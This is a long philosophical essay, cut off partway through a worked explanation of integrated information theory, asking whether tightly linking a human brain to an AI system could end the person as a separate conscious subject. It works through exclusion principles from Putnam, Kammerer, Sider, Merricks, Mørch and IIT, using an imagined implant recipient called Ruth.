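# Whether joining a human brain to an AI could end the human as a separate conscious subject

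## The worry about merging with AI, and the ideas needed to state it

A neural interface records from the brain, stimulates it, or does both. Engineers build these devices mainly to restore lost movement, speech or sight, but some developers hope eventually to join human brains to artificial intelligence so closely that the two work as one. Philosophers discussing this prospect usually ask whether the person would still be conscious afterwards, and whether she would still be the same person. There is a less familiar worry, based on theories of consciousness on which one conscious subject cannot exist inside another. If that is true, a brain joined tightly enough to a machine might stop being a separate conscious subject, because the joined system would be the subject instead.

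Suppose surgeons fit a woman called Ruth with a two-way link between her cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and an AI system. In the first year, the link lets her ask the system a question without speaking and get a short answer back. Every year after that, engineers add electrodes, speed up the traffic in both directions and connect more of the cortex. Nobody removes any of her brain. She still remembers her childhood and dislikes the same foods, and the only change her friends notice is that she is much better at quizzes. By the twentieth year, the moment-to-moment activity in her cortex depends on the AI system about as much as one half of her brain depends on the other.

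The worry is that at some point in those twenty years, there stopped being a subject who was Ruth alone. She has not died in any sense a doctor would recognise. Her neurons still work, and they may well contribute to an experience. But that experience would belong to the combined system of brain and machine, and no subject would remain whose physical basis was Ruth's brain alone. The larger subject might still be Ruth, depending on what makes someone the same person over time. Even then, she would have no point of view that was not also the machine's.

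A subject is a person or thing that has experiences, with a single point of view at any given moment. Two people watching a film together are two subjects, and if one has a toothache, the other does not feel it. Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it. A coffee machine measures the temperature of its water, but hardly anyone thinks the water feels hot to it.

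### Who wants to merge, and why

Ruth is invented, but Elon Musk has backed the idea of widening the link. He founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016, and his ambitions for it have always gone beyond medicine. Axios' *Elon Musk* presents his older argument that Homo sapiens became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small corners of the world, including zoos, and that a smarter AI could do the same to people. Neuralink's long-term aim was therefore "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence".

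Musk has not dropped the idea. On 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that Neuralink's goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). He argued that symbiosis would lead to an AI that is better for humanity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). The mission on Neuralink's website is more modest, to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs".

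In an interview on 23 September 2026, Musk argued that even a friendly AI willing to serve people would find them terribly slow, because a person peaks at about 100 bits a second while computers exchange trillions. Any technology that speeds up human communication would therefore, in his view, improve the alignment between people and machines. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports him as saying that without such technology, an AI talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree.

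On those figures the gap is a factor of about ten billion. A link a thousand times faster than today's human maximum would still leave the machine ten million times faster, and the reason for widening the link would be as good as before. So the argument has no obvious stopping point short of Ruth's twentieth year. It doesn't require anyone to disappear, since two minds could communicate very fast and stay separate, just as both partners in a biological symbiosis remain organisms. But Musk wants more traffic between brain and machine, and heavy traffic is part of what could turn them into a single subject. How much speed matters, compared with how the link is wired, depends on the theory of consciousness.

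People in Silicon Valley speak of "the Merge", which Vance, in *The Merge*, describes as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Present devices are a long way from this. Vance's main character, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain", but this overstates what the implant does. Its electrodes read signals in Arbaugh's motor cortex, which he uses to move a cursor.

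Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, reported on 2 November 2026 that Neuralink had since built Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, into its interface. According to Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, a participant in a trial for people who have lost their speech called up a Grok agent by thought and gave it a task, and also rang his wife in a synthesised voice. He was still sending requests to a separate program, much as he might with a keyboard.

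But the customers may not always be patients. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reported that Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, wants to put a chip into an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030. Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs a rival company, also plans to join brains to machines.

### Three ways a merger might end someone

Merging with an AI might replace the brain tissue that makes a person conscious with parts that cannot support consciousness. It might change her so much that the resulting person is someone else. Or it might absorb her into a larger conscious subject. These outcomes have different causes, and a precaution against one can be useless against another, though people tend to group all three as "losing yourself".

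The philosopher Susan Schneider set out the dangers of replacement and of excessive change in her book *Artificial You*, which Nautilus excerpted as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). She warns that if AI cannot be conscious, anyone who replaced the parts of their brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would end their life as a conscious being. They would become what philosophers call a zombie, a nonconscious imitation of their earlier self.

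Nobody knows whether the condition holds. Schneider thinks experiment could help, and *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider 2020) describes what she calls the chip test. Surgeons replace some neural tissue in a region that underlies consciousness with a chip, and researchers then look for signs of loss in the patient's behaviour and reports. If an aspect of her experience has gone, that kind of chip is not an adequate substitute for the tissue. The test is less informative when the patient says she feels fine, because a chip that reproduced every input and output of the tissue would lead to the same reports whether or not she still had the experience. Some doubt would therefore remain.

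Schneider's other warning is about identity over time, which is what makes a woman the same person as the child in an old photograph. This is easy to confuse with unity at a time, which is what makes several experiences belong to one subject at one moment. If a woman smells toast while she hears a kettle whistle, she has both in a single experience. If she smells the toast while her husband hears the kettle in another room, both experiences occur, but nobody has them together. Memories and photographs are relevant to whether someone is the same person over time, but they do not determine how many subjects there are at a given moment.

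To make the identity problem vivid, Turner and Schneider imagine a shop, the Center for Mind Design, that sells an enhancement bundle called Merge. Over five years it gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud. Whether she should buy it depends on her essential properties, meaning those she must keep in order to go on existing at all, and philosophers disagree about what they are:

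- On brain-based materialism a person is essentially her brain and body, so Merge would kill her by replacing them.
- On psychological theories she survives if enough of her memories, beliefs and personality carry over. Merge might manage that, or might alter her too radically.
- On a dualist theory everything depends on whether her soul stays with the enhanced brain, and it is hard to see how the shop could guarantee it.
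- On the no-self view there was never a self to lose, and she can decide on other grounds.

Many enthusiasts for merging, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, favour a version of the psychological theory on which a person is a pattern of information processing that could run on other hardware. Schneider objects that patterns can be copied. In her example, Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan is ill and has his brain scanned so that he can live on in an android body. The android wakes up believing it is Jake, but the man who was scanned is still alive and still ill. Both have the pattern and only one of them can be Jake, so having the pattern is not enough. Requiring that a person also trace a continuous path through space and time would pick out the man in the scanner as Jake, but it would also mean that no one can survive by uploading.

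Too much change can also come from the partner in a merger. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu consider a device that directly links two people's brains; they don't discuss AI. They call a merger complete when the two people end up with a single blended psychology, and they say that a rapid complete merger could amount to a kind of death. Their reason is based on the difference between psychological connectedness, the direct links between someone's memories, intentions and traits, and psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten well. She is continuous with the child but barely connected to her. A sudden merger could preserve continuity while breaking most of the connections.

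Ruth's brain is intact, so she has no reason to worry under brain-based materialism. Her memories and character have carried over, which should satisfy the psychological theories. No copy of her exists, and she has traced one continuous path through the world. She has even taken Turner and Schneider's practical advice that AI components should supplement intact brain tissue, not replace it. They add that a radical enough supplement might still be fatal, depending on what a person's essential properties turn out to be. The threat to Ruth comes instead from a rule about which systems can be subjects, and keeping her brain whole doesn't protect her from it.

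### Absorption

A thing usually stays what it is when it becomes part of something bigger. A wheel on a bicycle is still a wheel, and a violinist in an orchestra is still a violinist. If being a conscious subject were like being a wheel in this respect, Ruth could become part of a system of any size and still have her own experiences.

When a city annexes a self-governing village, the streets, houses and residents stay where they were, but the village stops being a municipality because the law allows only one municipality on any piece of land. Absorption is the same kind of change in a subject. A system that was a subject stops being one because a larger system containing it is now a subject, even if nothing inside the smaller system has broken.

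The legal rule in the example corresponds to an exclusion principle, which is any rule that forbids two overlapping systems from both being conscious subjects at once. Systems overlap when they share physical parts, as two terraced houses share a wall. Subjects could also overlap by sharing an experience, which is harder to picture because two people with headaches ordinarily have separate ones. Nesting is overlap in which one system lies wholly inside the other. If a choir had an experience of its own, in addition to those of its singers, the singers would be nested subjects. An anti-nesting principle forbids a system and another nested inside it from both being conscious subjects at once. Nesting is the case that matters for Ruth because her whole brain is inside the joined system.

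Absorption therefore differs from the mergers that Zohny and Savulescu describe. Following the philosopher John Danaher and colleagues, they define a mind merger as the combining of originally distinct minds into a unified one. Absorption needs only one mind at the start. The AI need not have had any experience before the link went in, as long as brain and machine together can form a subject. Absorption also doesn't require two personalities to blend. Zohny and Savulescu also discuss the danger that one partner ends up "locked out" while the other controls everything the pair says and does. That would be dreadful, but the locked-out partner would still exist and suffer it, whereas no such person exists after absorption.

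It would also be hard to detect. The chip test depends on a patient noticing that something is missing, and Ruth is missing nothing, because her visual cortex still processes what she sees and her speech areas still produce sentences. If someone asks her whether she is all right, they will hear a yes. On an exclusion principle, that answer might come from the larger subject or from a brain that is no longer a subject by itself, and the words would be the same.

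The dangers of replacement and absorption rest on roughly opposite assumptions about machine parts. Replacement is a threat if machine parts cannot support consciousness, while absorption is a threat if they can at least help to support it, since otherwise the joined system could hardly be a subject. Evidence that eases one worry is therefore likely to increase the other. The assumptions are not exact opposites, because a chip might be able to contribute to a large conscious system without being able to replace a particular piece of cortex. Still, anyone who is unworried about replacement because she thinks silicon can support consciousness as well as neurons can has, if anything, more reason to think about absorption.

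For Ruth to be absorbed, the brain and machine together must be the sort of system that could be a subject, and some exclusion principle, a rule against one subject existing inside another, must be true. Without such a principle, she could go on as a subject inside a larger one, perhaps without either ever finding out about the other. The principle must also make the larger system the subject. If it makes the smaller one the subject instead, the larger subject never comes into being, and Ruth remains a subject however wide the link becomes. Under integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a calculation determines which system is the subject, and the result can go either way.

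## Rules against one subject inside another, and which side each rule favours

Most exclusion principles can be applied without calculation. The philosophers who proposed them usually wanted to avoid a particular absurd conclusion, and this largely determined which system the rule disqualified. Some disqualified the whole to avoid saying that a swarm of bees or a country has feelings of its own. Others disqualified the parts to avoid saying that every woman contains thousands of slightly smaller conscious women. Although none of them was writing about brain implants, Ruth's brain is part of the joined system, so a rule against conscious parts could disqualify her as a subject, while a rule against conscious wholes mostly would not.

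### Rules that disqualify the whole

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued for functionalism about pain, the view that being in pain depends on how an organism's internal states are organised, whatever they are made of. He modelled an organism as a machine with a table. For every combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's movements. On his view, an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, which he thought would require something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage.

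A swarm of bees might have such a table too, so Putnam added that no organism capable of feeling pain has "a decomposition into parts which separately possess" the same kind of organisation. Barnett (2008) develops this example in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, imagining a giant human figure that destroys everything in its path and turns out to be a swarm of bees. In deciding whether to fire missiles at it, we would count the suffering of each bee, but it seems absurd to add the suffering of the swarm.

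We can apply the clause to Ruth by dividing the joined system at the link into two parts, her brain and the AI. Her brain qualifies because it has preferences, learns and registers damage. The wording doesn't make clear whether the AI must qualify too. If every part must qualify, the clause disqualifies the joined system only when the AI could feel pain on its own. Otherwise, the clause doesn't rule out the joined system under this division, and Ruth and the joined system might both feel pain. If one qualifying part is enough, Ruth's brain disqualifies the joined system whatever the AI is like. Ruth survives as a subject on either reading, because the clause rules out consciousness only in wholes.

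Both readings have problems. People who have lost a whole cerebral hemisphere still feel pain, so an ordinary brain may well divide into two parts that each qualify. If so, even the reading on which every part must qualify would disqualify Ruth before any link was fitted. The reading on which one part is enough has further problems. Roelofs, in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, recounts the philosopher Ned Block's objection that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites might not count as able to feel pain. A more charitable interpretation, also based on Block, is that the clause applies only where the conscious parts play a crucial role in making the whole conscious. This excludes parasites, but Ruth's brain obviously plays such a role, so the clause still disqualifies the joined system.

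This interpretation would hurt a human being in one arrangement. Block imagined tiny conscious organisms taking over the work of some of a person's neurons. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, points out that on a strong reading of Putnam's rule, even one such organism would make the person unconscious without changing her behaviour. A conscious chip that replaced some of Ruth's neurons might do the same, since she would then be the whole and the chip a part of her. Ruth has kept all her neurons, so her brain without the machine still qualifies. Here, at least, the advice to supplement the brain without replacing any of it protects her.

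She could also fail the test for reasons unrelated to exclusion. Suppose that by the twentieth year her preferences and learning depend on circuits on both sides of the link, and her brain alone no longer has the right organisation. Her brain would then fail Putnam's other conditions, as it would after a severe injury, whether or not we accept the clause about parts.

Putnam's only argument for the clause was the example of the bees, and it is doubtful that the example supports it. Barnett asks whether a pair of carrots could feel pain when someone bites into one of them. This seems as absurd as a pair of people feeling pain, although nobody thinks either carrot is conscious. He concludes that our intuition about swarms comes from a naive conception of conscious beings as having no parts, but he doesn't argue that this conception is correct. If he is right about the source, the intuition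 counts against brains as much as against swarms, so it gives no reason to prefer Ruth's brain to the joined system.

Kammerer tried to keep what was attractive in the rule and drop the rest. He was replying to Eric Schwitzgebel, who had argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because the country as a whole monitors itself, processes information and pursues goals at least as well as a rabbit does. Kammerer's principle concerns a whole whose organisation would normally be enough for some conscious state. The whole lacks that state if at least one of its parts plays a role that meets both of these conditions:

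- **A.** The part can play the role only by having conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or what it should do.
- **B.** If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organisation sufficient for the conscious state.

*Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel 2016) condenses this into one rule. If a larger entity acts as if it were conscious because smaller entities inside it consciously represent it, then it isn't conscious. The rule excludes the United States, because Americans do much of what makes their country look like an agent by thinking about the country. It does not exclude Schwitzgebel's imaginary "Antarean Antheads", which look like woolly mammoths and talk like people but have ten million insects in place of neurons, because the insects don't know they are part of a larger animal.

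In Ruth's first year, the joined system answers quiz questions because she decides to consult the machine and knows what they can do together. This is close to Schwitzgebel's example of a car and its driver, and the principle plausibly denies the combination a conscious state of its own. By the twentieth year, her cortex and the machine exchange signals without her thinking about the joined system. Condition A then fails, so the principle no longer rules out the joined system, which may be conscious, at the stage when the worry about merging becomes serious. But Ruth would still be a subject, because the principle never takes a conscious state away from a part.

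However, it might limit what she could consciously think. Kammerer imagines that clever organisms in his brain make him talk about a theorem too complex for any normal human to understand. He can have conscious thoughts about the theorem if they rewire his brain once and then leave it alone, but not if they have to keep intervening with him in mind, even though he can hear himself talking about it. If a conscious AI replaced the organisms and counted as part of Ruth, she might give a fluent lecture on the theorem without any conscious thoughts about it.

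Schwitzgebel objects that the principle makes consciousness depend on the wrong things. In his example, Leo handles video from part of the Tonga Trench for a conscious group. On Monday he doesn't know the group exists, and on Tuesday he finds out but carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues out of obligation to the group. On Thursday he feels better. His work is identical on all four days, yet on one natural reading of condition A, the group loses its visual experience of that part of the trench on Wednesday and regains it on Thursday. Ruth could cause the same kind of temporary loss by keeping her link switched on one gloomy afternoon for the joined system's sake. Kammerer could interpret the condition more strictly, so that a passing mood makes no difference, but Schwitzgebel suspects that a strict enough version would never apply to anything.

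He also doubts the principle's motivation. Kammerer defends it as a kind of economy, saying we should ascribe consciousness to a thing only if the mental states of other subjects can't explain its behaviour. But cells may be able to explain everything a human being does, and nobody concludes that people lack consciousness. Explanations that refer to the group can also be simpler. Saying that an army landed at a certain beach because it gave the clearest path to the capital is much shorter than describing every private's motives. These objections are serious, but they give no reason to think Ruth stops being conscious. If the principle is false, the joined system may be conscious in more cases than Kammerer allows, and Ruth is conscious too unless some other rule excludes her.

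### Rules that disqualify the part

Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing with the property do not have it themselves. Being a house is maximal. All of a house except one window has walls, a roof and a door, and would have been a house if the window had never existed, but nobody counts it as a second house. Being a cat is also maximal, and Sider argues that being conscious is too.

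His example is Martha, who has all her fingers. All of Martha except her right index finger includes a working brain and is atom for atom like Mary, who has lost that finger and is certainly conscious. Still, most people would count one conscious being where Martha is sitting. Sider explains this by saying that something counts as conscious only if it is the "largest" conscious thing in the vicinity. Michael Burke had already suggested in 1994 that our concept of a thinker is maximal.

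On this view, whether something is conscious depends partly on what is outside it, as absorption requires. If the joined system qualifies as conscious and Ruth's brain is a large part of it, the larger system is the subject.

But on Sider's version of the rule, Ruth would lose very little. He calls a thing conscious* if it meets every intrinsic requirement for consciousness, whether or not it is part of something larger. The part of Martha that excludes her finger is conscious*, and only what Sider calls a "technicality" keeps it from being conscious. He thinks the technicality exists because it gives people a manageable number of conscious beings to count and refer to. Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, infers that the conscious and the merely conscious* do not differ in experience. Ruth's brain would therefore no longer count as conscious, but its experiences, such as the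 smell of toast, would not change.

The rule also has a narrow scope. In a review of Merricks's work, Sider says that to be conscious is roughly to be conscious* and not part of a "slightly larger" conscious* being. Merricks takes the rule to concern larger things with the same thoughts, so it would allow billions of conscious beings to make up a conscious* whole, as cells make up a body. A brain with a small implant is slightly larger than the brain alone and has much the same thoughts, so the rule applies to Ruth in her first year, when it hardly matters. A brain joined to a large AI system is much larger and presumably has thoughts that Ruth doesn't, so the rule probably wouldn't apply, and Ruth and the combined system could both be conscious.

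Merricks rejects conscious* parts, which he regards as conscious beings under another name. If there were myriads of them where he is, he argues, a haircut would destroy some of them, and contemplating one would be like contemplating murder. He accepts only the rough form of maximality, that no large part of a conscious being is conscious. If a joined system is conscious and has Ruth's brain as a large part, this rule implies that she has really been absorbed, and that nothing like her experience remains in the brain as a separate subject. Merricks also holds that consciousness is intrinsic, so whether a thing is conscious can't depend on its surroundings, and that physical facts don't settle which collections of atoms make up a conscious being. On his view, even a perfect scan of Ruth, the link and the machine couldn't establish whether she had been absorbed.

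In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger shares the conviction that there is only one experiencer in his chair. He doesn't mind the idea that billions of overlapping bodies are digesting the same piece of chocolate, but he finds it incredible that billions of experiencers are tasting it. However, he also suggests that many overlapping brains might all support the same self. If so, Ruth's brain and the joined system might both support her, and counting only one experiencer wouldn't mean that either had displaced the other.

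Maximality also poses a problem for anyone who expects the joined system to be conscious because it runs the right program. Pruss (2019), in *Functionalism and maximalism*, argues that functionalists cannot accept maximality. He adapts John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. In Pruss's version, a bored clerk does this with one stylus and one wax tablet. If the right processing is enough for a mind, the clerk, stylus and tablet together should have one. But the clerk makes up nearly all of that system and plainly has a mind of his own. A functionalist who accepted maximality would have to say that the clerk blacks out when he picks up the stylus. If the rule applied only to systems with the same thoughts, the clerk would stay conscious, because he doesn't understand the Chinese and so his thoughts differ from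 the system's. Ruth would stay conscious for the same reason.

Some panpsychists treat the disappearance of the part as a physical event, not a result of how people count subjects. Panpsychists believe that consciousness is a fundamental feature of matter and that even particles have a very simple form of it, so they have to explain how billions of tiny experiences in a brain become one person's experience. Mørch, in *The fusion view of mental combination (and how IIT can help)*, presents an answer that Timothy Sprigge and William Seager have also defended. On this view, when conscious particles come together in particular ways, their experiences fuse into one. The particles lose their individual consciousness, and only the whole is conscious.

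Fusion follows a fundamental law and turns the old experiences into a new one without creating anything from nothing. If Ruth's brain fused with the machine, her experience would go into making the larger one. She would cease to be a separate subject even if the AI had never been a subject, because on this view the particles in its chips have their own experiences to contribute.

Mørch acknowledges that particles inside a brain appear to obey the same physical laws as particles anywhere else, although one might expect them to behave differently if their experiences had fused. Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, objects that a panpsychist who lets new consciousness emerge in this way gives up whatever advantage panpsychism had. The view also needs a condition for when fusion occurs, since not every pile of particles has a mind. Mørch proposes borrowing one from integrated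 information theory, and whether Ruth fused with the machine would then depend on the theory's calculation.

### Rules that leave the result open

Integrated information theory allows only one subject among overlapping systems, the one with the highest φs. φs measures how much of its effect on itself a system would lose if it were cut at its weakest link. The rule doesn't depend on size, so the subject could be the joined system, Ruth's brain, or some of her cortex together with some of the machine. In the last case, neither her brain nor the whole joined system would be the subject. Roelofs notes that the rule has to choose between different levels of organisation, but doesn't settle in advance which one will be the subject.

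Miller's argument against overlap doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. He calls a set of experiences unified if there is something it is like to have them together. A set is bounded if its members are unified with each other and with no experience outside the set. He takes both to be essential to being a subject. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, adopts the same definition for anyone who thinks, as David Hume did, that a subject is nothing over and above its experiences. Suppose Ruth smells toast and hears a kettle, and the machine contributes a third experience, perhaps of a radar image. The argument then goes as follows:

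1. If the joined system is a subject with all three experiences, the toast and the kettle are unified with the radar image.
2. If Ruth is a subject with only the toast and the kettle, those two experiences are unified with each other and with nothing else.
3. So if both are subjects, the toast and the kettle both are and are not unified with the radar image, which is a contradiction.

Miller was arguing against cosmopsychism, the view that the whole universe is one conscious subject and human subjects are parts of it. He points out that the size of the subjects makes no difference. A particle in a brain, a brain in a joined system and a person in a conscious universe all raise the same problem.

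So Ruth and the joined system can't both be subjects of those experiences. If the machine's experience is unified with hers, then by definition her two experiences are only part of a larger subject's, and she is no longer a subject. If it isn't, she remains a subject, and no larger subject has all three experiences. The definition can't settle which has happened, because it doesn't specify what kind of physical connection unifies experiences. A fast link might do it, or a densely wired one, or perhaps no link could.

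Someone who thinks a subject is distinct from its experiences can avoid the contradiction. On this view, associated with Descartes, the subject is a thing that has the experiences, or a container they occur in. One experience could then have two owners, as a house can. Miller favours a solution of this kind, in which unity is relative to a subject. The experiences of the toast and the kettle are bounded for Ruth, but unified with the radar image for the joined system. Ruth doesn't have the radar experience, so there is no reason for it to be unified with anything for her. Miller suspects that philosophers such as Galen Strawson, who identify subjects with their experiences, can't use this solution.

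Mørch replies that we never find a separate owner when we examine our experience, and that we can explain why someone's experiences belong together without one. Such owners would be an unnecessary kind of thing, and giving one experience two of them would add unnecessary copies. This is much weaker than the original argument, which held that a second subject was contradictory and therefore impossible. It implies only that a second subject is unnecessary, so someone with independent evidence that the joined system was conscious would have a reason to accept the extra owner.

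Roelofs defends another way out, which is to drop the requirement that a subject be bounded, so that any set of unified experiences counts as a subject. Ruth would then go on existing inside the joined system, but so would the subject of all her visual experiences, and the subject of her visual experiences minus one pixel. Mørch thinks this definition is wrong, because we can easily conceive of someone's visual experiences without a separate subject who has only those, while a unified and bounded set with no subject seems inconceivable. Even if Roelofs is right, Ruth would survive only in the sense in which her visual experience already counts as a subject inside her.

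The argument has a more important gap in Ruth's case. It rules out two subjects sharing an experience, but Ruth and the joined system may share only neurons. Miller assumes that a subject inside another shares its experiences, and Mørch infers that physical systems can't nest from the claim that experiences can't. But Roelofs points out that the consciousness of a part need not be related to that of the whole, as the example of the sentient parasite shows. Mørch herself says that conjoined twins who seem to share a sensation must have separate copies of it. Similarly, one set of neurons might support two experiences of toast, Ruth's and the joined system's. To rule this out, the argument needs the further premise that a single piece of brain activity can't support two experiences at once. That premise is plausible, but it is about how brains produce experience, so no definition of a subject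 can establish it.

### Theories with no rule, and what adding one would do

Many scientific theories of consciousness contain no exclusion principle. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a central hub that makes information available to many specialised systems in the brain. Recurrent processing theory links it to feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Mørch points out that removing one neuron from a workspace would still leave a workspace, and removing a different neuron instead would leave a slightly different one. If being a workspace is enough for consciousness, an ordinary brain contains an enormous number of overlapping subjects, and recurrent processing theory has the same problem.

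As they stand, these theories give Ruth no reason to fear absorption. If the joined system had a workspace of its own, both it and Ruth would be conscious. The link could still harm her by disrupting her own workspace, but any strong enough interference with a brain could do that.

Mørch thinks such theories should add a rule, and mentions counting only the largest qualifying system, or the most complex, or perhaps the smallest. If only the largest workspace counts, Ruth's brain would stop being a subject in its own right as soon as it became part of a larger one. That might happen long before the link was as tight as the connection between the halves of her brain. If the machine became one more specialised system served by her hub, the workspace would already be slightly larger than her brain's. At that stage the new subject would have almost exactly the experiences Ruth would have had anyway,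 and the difference would become serious only as the machine contributed more.

A "largest system wins" clause would also have consequences beyond brain implants. If Schwitzgebel is right that the United States meets every plausible materialist test for consciousness, the clause would imply that the country is a subject and its citizens are not. That is false, since Americans are conscious. Anyone who adds the clause therefore needs a criterion that excludes countries without excluding everything larger than a brain, because that would also exclude the joined system.

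If the smallest qualifying workspace is the subject, no larger system can displace Ruth's brain by including it. But that workspace might well be smaller than the one she has now, because a workspace can lose a few neurons and still work. Defenders of the theory would then have to explain which of many equally small candidates was the subject, and whether that subject was Ruth.

The table gives the results for Ruth, assuming that the joined system meets each theory's other conditions for consciousness and that her brain would still qualify on its own.

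| Rule | What remains a subject | Result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's clause, if every part must qualify | Her brain and the AI, if each could feel pain alone; if the AI could not, her brain and perhaps the joined system | Survives |
| Putnam's clause, if one part is enough | Her brain | Survives |
| Kammerer's principle | Her brain, and the joined system too unless its abilities depend on conscious thoughts about it | Survives |
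| Maximality, as Sider understands it | The larger system, if it is slightly larger and has the same thoughts | Keeps her experiences but no longer counts as "conscious" |
| Maximality, as Merricks understands it | The larger system, if her brain is a large part of it | Absorption |
| Fusion view | The fused whole | Absorption, if brain and machine fuse |
| Integrated information theory | The system with the highest φs, whatever its size | Absorption, if the joined system has the highest φs |
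| Miller and Mørch's argument | Whatever has a unified and bounded set of experiences | Absorption, if her experiences are unified with the machine's |
| Global workspace and recurrent processing theories as they stand | Every system that qualifies | Survives, perhaps inside a larger subject |
| The same theories with a "largest system wins" clause | The largest system that qualifies | Absorption |
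| The same theories with a "smallest system wins" clause | The smallest system that qualifies | No absorption, but the subject may be only part of her brain |

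## How integrated information theory decides which system is the subject

Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) start from what they take to be true of every experience. For example, an experience is a single whole, and it is definite, meaning it includes some things and leaves out everything else. They then look for physical systems with matching properties. On their view, the physical basis of a subject must affect itself as a whole and have a definite border. Most of the mathematics serves to find that border. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full procedure.

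### From probabilities to a cause and an effect

IIT describes a system as a set of units, such as neurons or transistors, each of which can be in a small number of states, often just ON and OFF. The description consists entirely of transition probabilities, which give the chance that each possible state of the whole system will lead to each possible state one step later. In principle, an experimenter has to find these probabilities by setting the units to every combination of states and recording what follows, because some states might never come up while simply watching the system.

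*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) uses a ring of three units, which is small enough to work through by hand. A sends a signal to B, B to C, and C back to A. At each step, every unit copies the unit behind it, with a 0.75 chance of copying correctly. All three units are ON now, so the chance that all three will be ON at the next step is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.42.

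The procedure begins with a candidate system and treats everything outside it as background. The whole ring has no background, but if the candidate is only A and B, then C is background. To calculate effects, we hold C in its present state, ON. Causes depend on the state C was in a moment ago, which we don't know, so Albantakis and colleagues consider every state C might have been in and weight each by its probability, given the ring's present state. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, who published this part of the theory eight months earlier in *System Integrated Information* (2023), held the background in its present state for both causes and effects. In both versions, background units can change a candidate's score without belonging to it.

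The next step is to find the effect that the candidate's present state specifies most strongly. For each possible next state, we multiply two quantities:

- **Selectivity** is the probability of that next state, given the present one.
- **Informativeness** is how far the present state raises that probability above chance, where chance is the average over all the states the system could have started in. IIT measures the rise with a base-2 logarithm, which counts doublings, so an eightfold rise scores 3.

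From a random start, the ring would have a 0.125 probability of being all ON at the next step. The present state raises this to 0.42, which is about 1.75 doublings. Multiplying the new probability by the number of doublings gives the intrinsic information, about 0.74 ibits. Every other next state scores lower, so all ON is the ring's effect state, although the ring will end up in some other state 58% of the time.

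The same method applied backwards gives the cause state, the earlier state that best accounts for the present one. For the ring, this is also all ON, with the same score.

### Finding the weakest link

A system can have effects on itself without acting as a whole. Two clocks on a shelf each determine their own next position, but neither affects the other. To test whether a candidate system acts as a whole, we divide it into two or more parts, cut connections between them, and calculate how much weaker the cause and effect become. We cut a connection by replacing its signal with noise, so that the receiving unit behaves as if the sender were equally likely to be in any state. A unit in the ring would then have a 0.5 chance of being ON, instead of 0.75.

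The loss on the effect side is the integrated effect information:

$$\varphi_e(s,\theta)=p_e(s'_e\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_e(s'_e\mid s)}{p_e^{\theta}(s'_e\mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the system's present state, $\theta$ (theta) is the cut, and $s'_e$ is the effect state we have already found. The term $p_e(s'_e\mid s)$ is the probability that the intact system moves from its present state to the effect state. The same term marked with $\theta$ is the probability of that move after the cut. The formula has the same form as the one for intrinsic information, but it compares the intact system with the cut system instead of with chance.

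The loss on the cause side is the integrated cause information:

$$\varphi_c(s,\theta)=p_c^{\leftarrow}(s'_c\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{p_c(s\mid s'_c)}{p_c^{\theta}(s\mid s'_c)}$$

The term with the backward arrow is the probability that the system was in the cause state, $s'_c$, a moment ago, given its present state. The fraction compares how likely the cause state was to produce the present state with and without the cut. In both formulas, a negative result counts as zero.

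A system has to affect itself and also be affected by itself, so for each cut we keep the smaller of the two losses:

$$\varphi_s(s,\theta)=\min\{\varphi_c(s,\theta),\ \varphi_e(s,\theta)\}$$

The system's φs is the value of this expression at its weakest link, the minimum partition.

For each part, we can cut its inputs, its outputs, or both. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall et al., 2022 preprint) explains why this is necessary with the example of a part that receives signals from the rest of a system but sends none back. Such a part is like someone listening to a radio station. If we could only cut both directions at once, we would disrupt the listener, record a loss, and wrongly conclude that station and listener form one system. Cutting only the listener's outputs changes nothing, so the loss is zero and so is φs. A and B on their own score zero for the same reason, because A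 affects B but B can influence A only through C, which is background.

Bigger cuts usually cause larger losses, even between groups that hardly interact, so the cut with the smallest loss isn't necessarily the weakest link. In a candidate with ten units, separating one unit from the other nine in both directions cuts 18 possible connections, while separating two groups of five cuts 50. Marshall and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the largest loss that the cut could cause in any system of that size. They prove that this maximum, in ibits, equals the number of possible connections cut.

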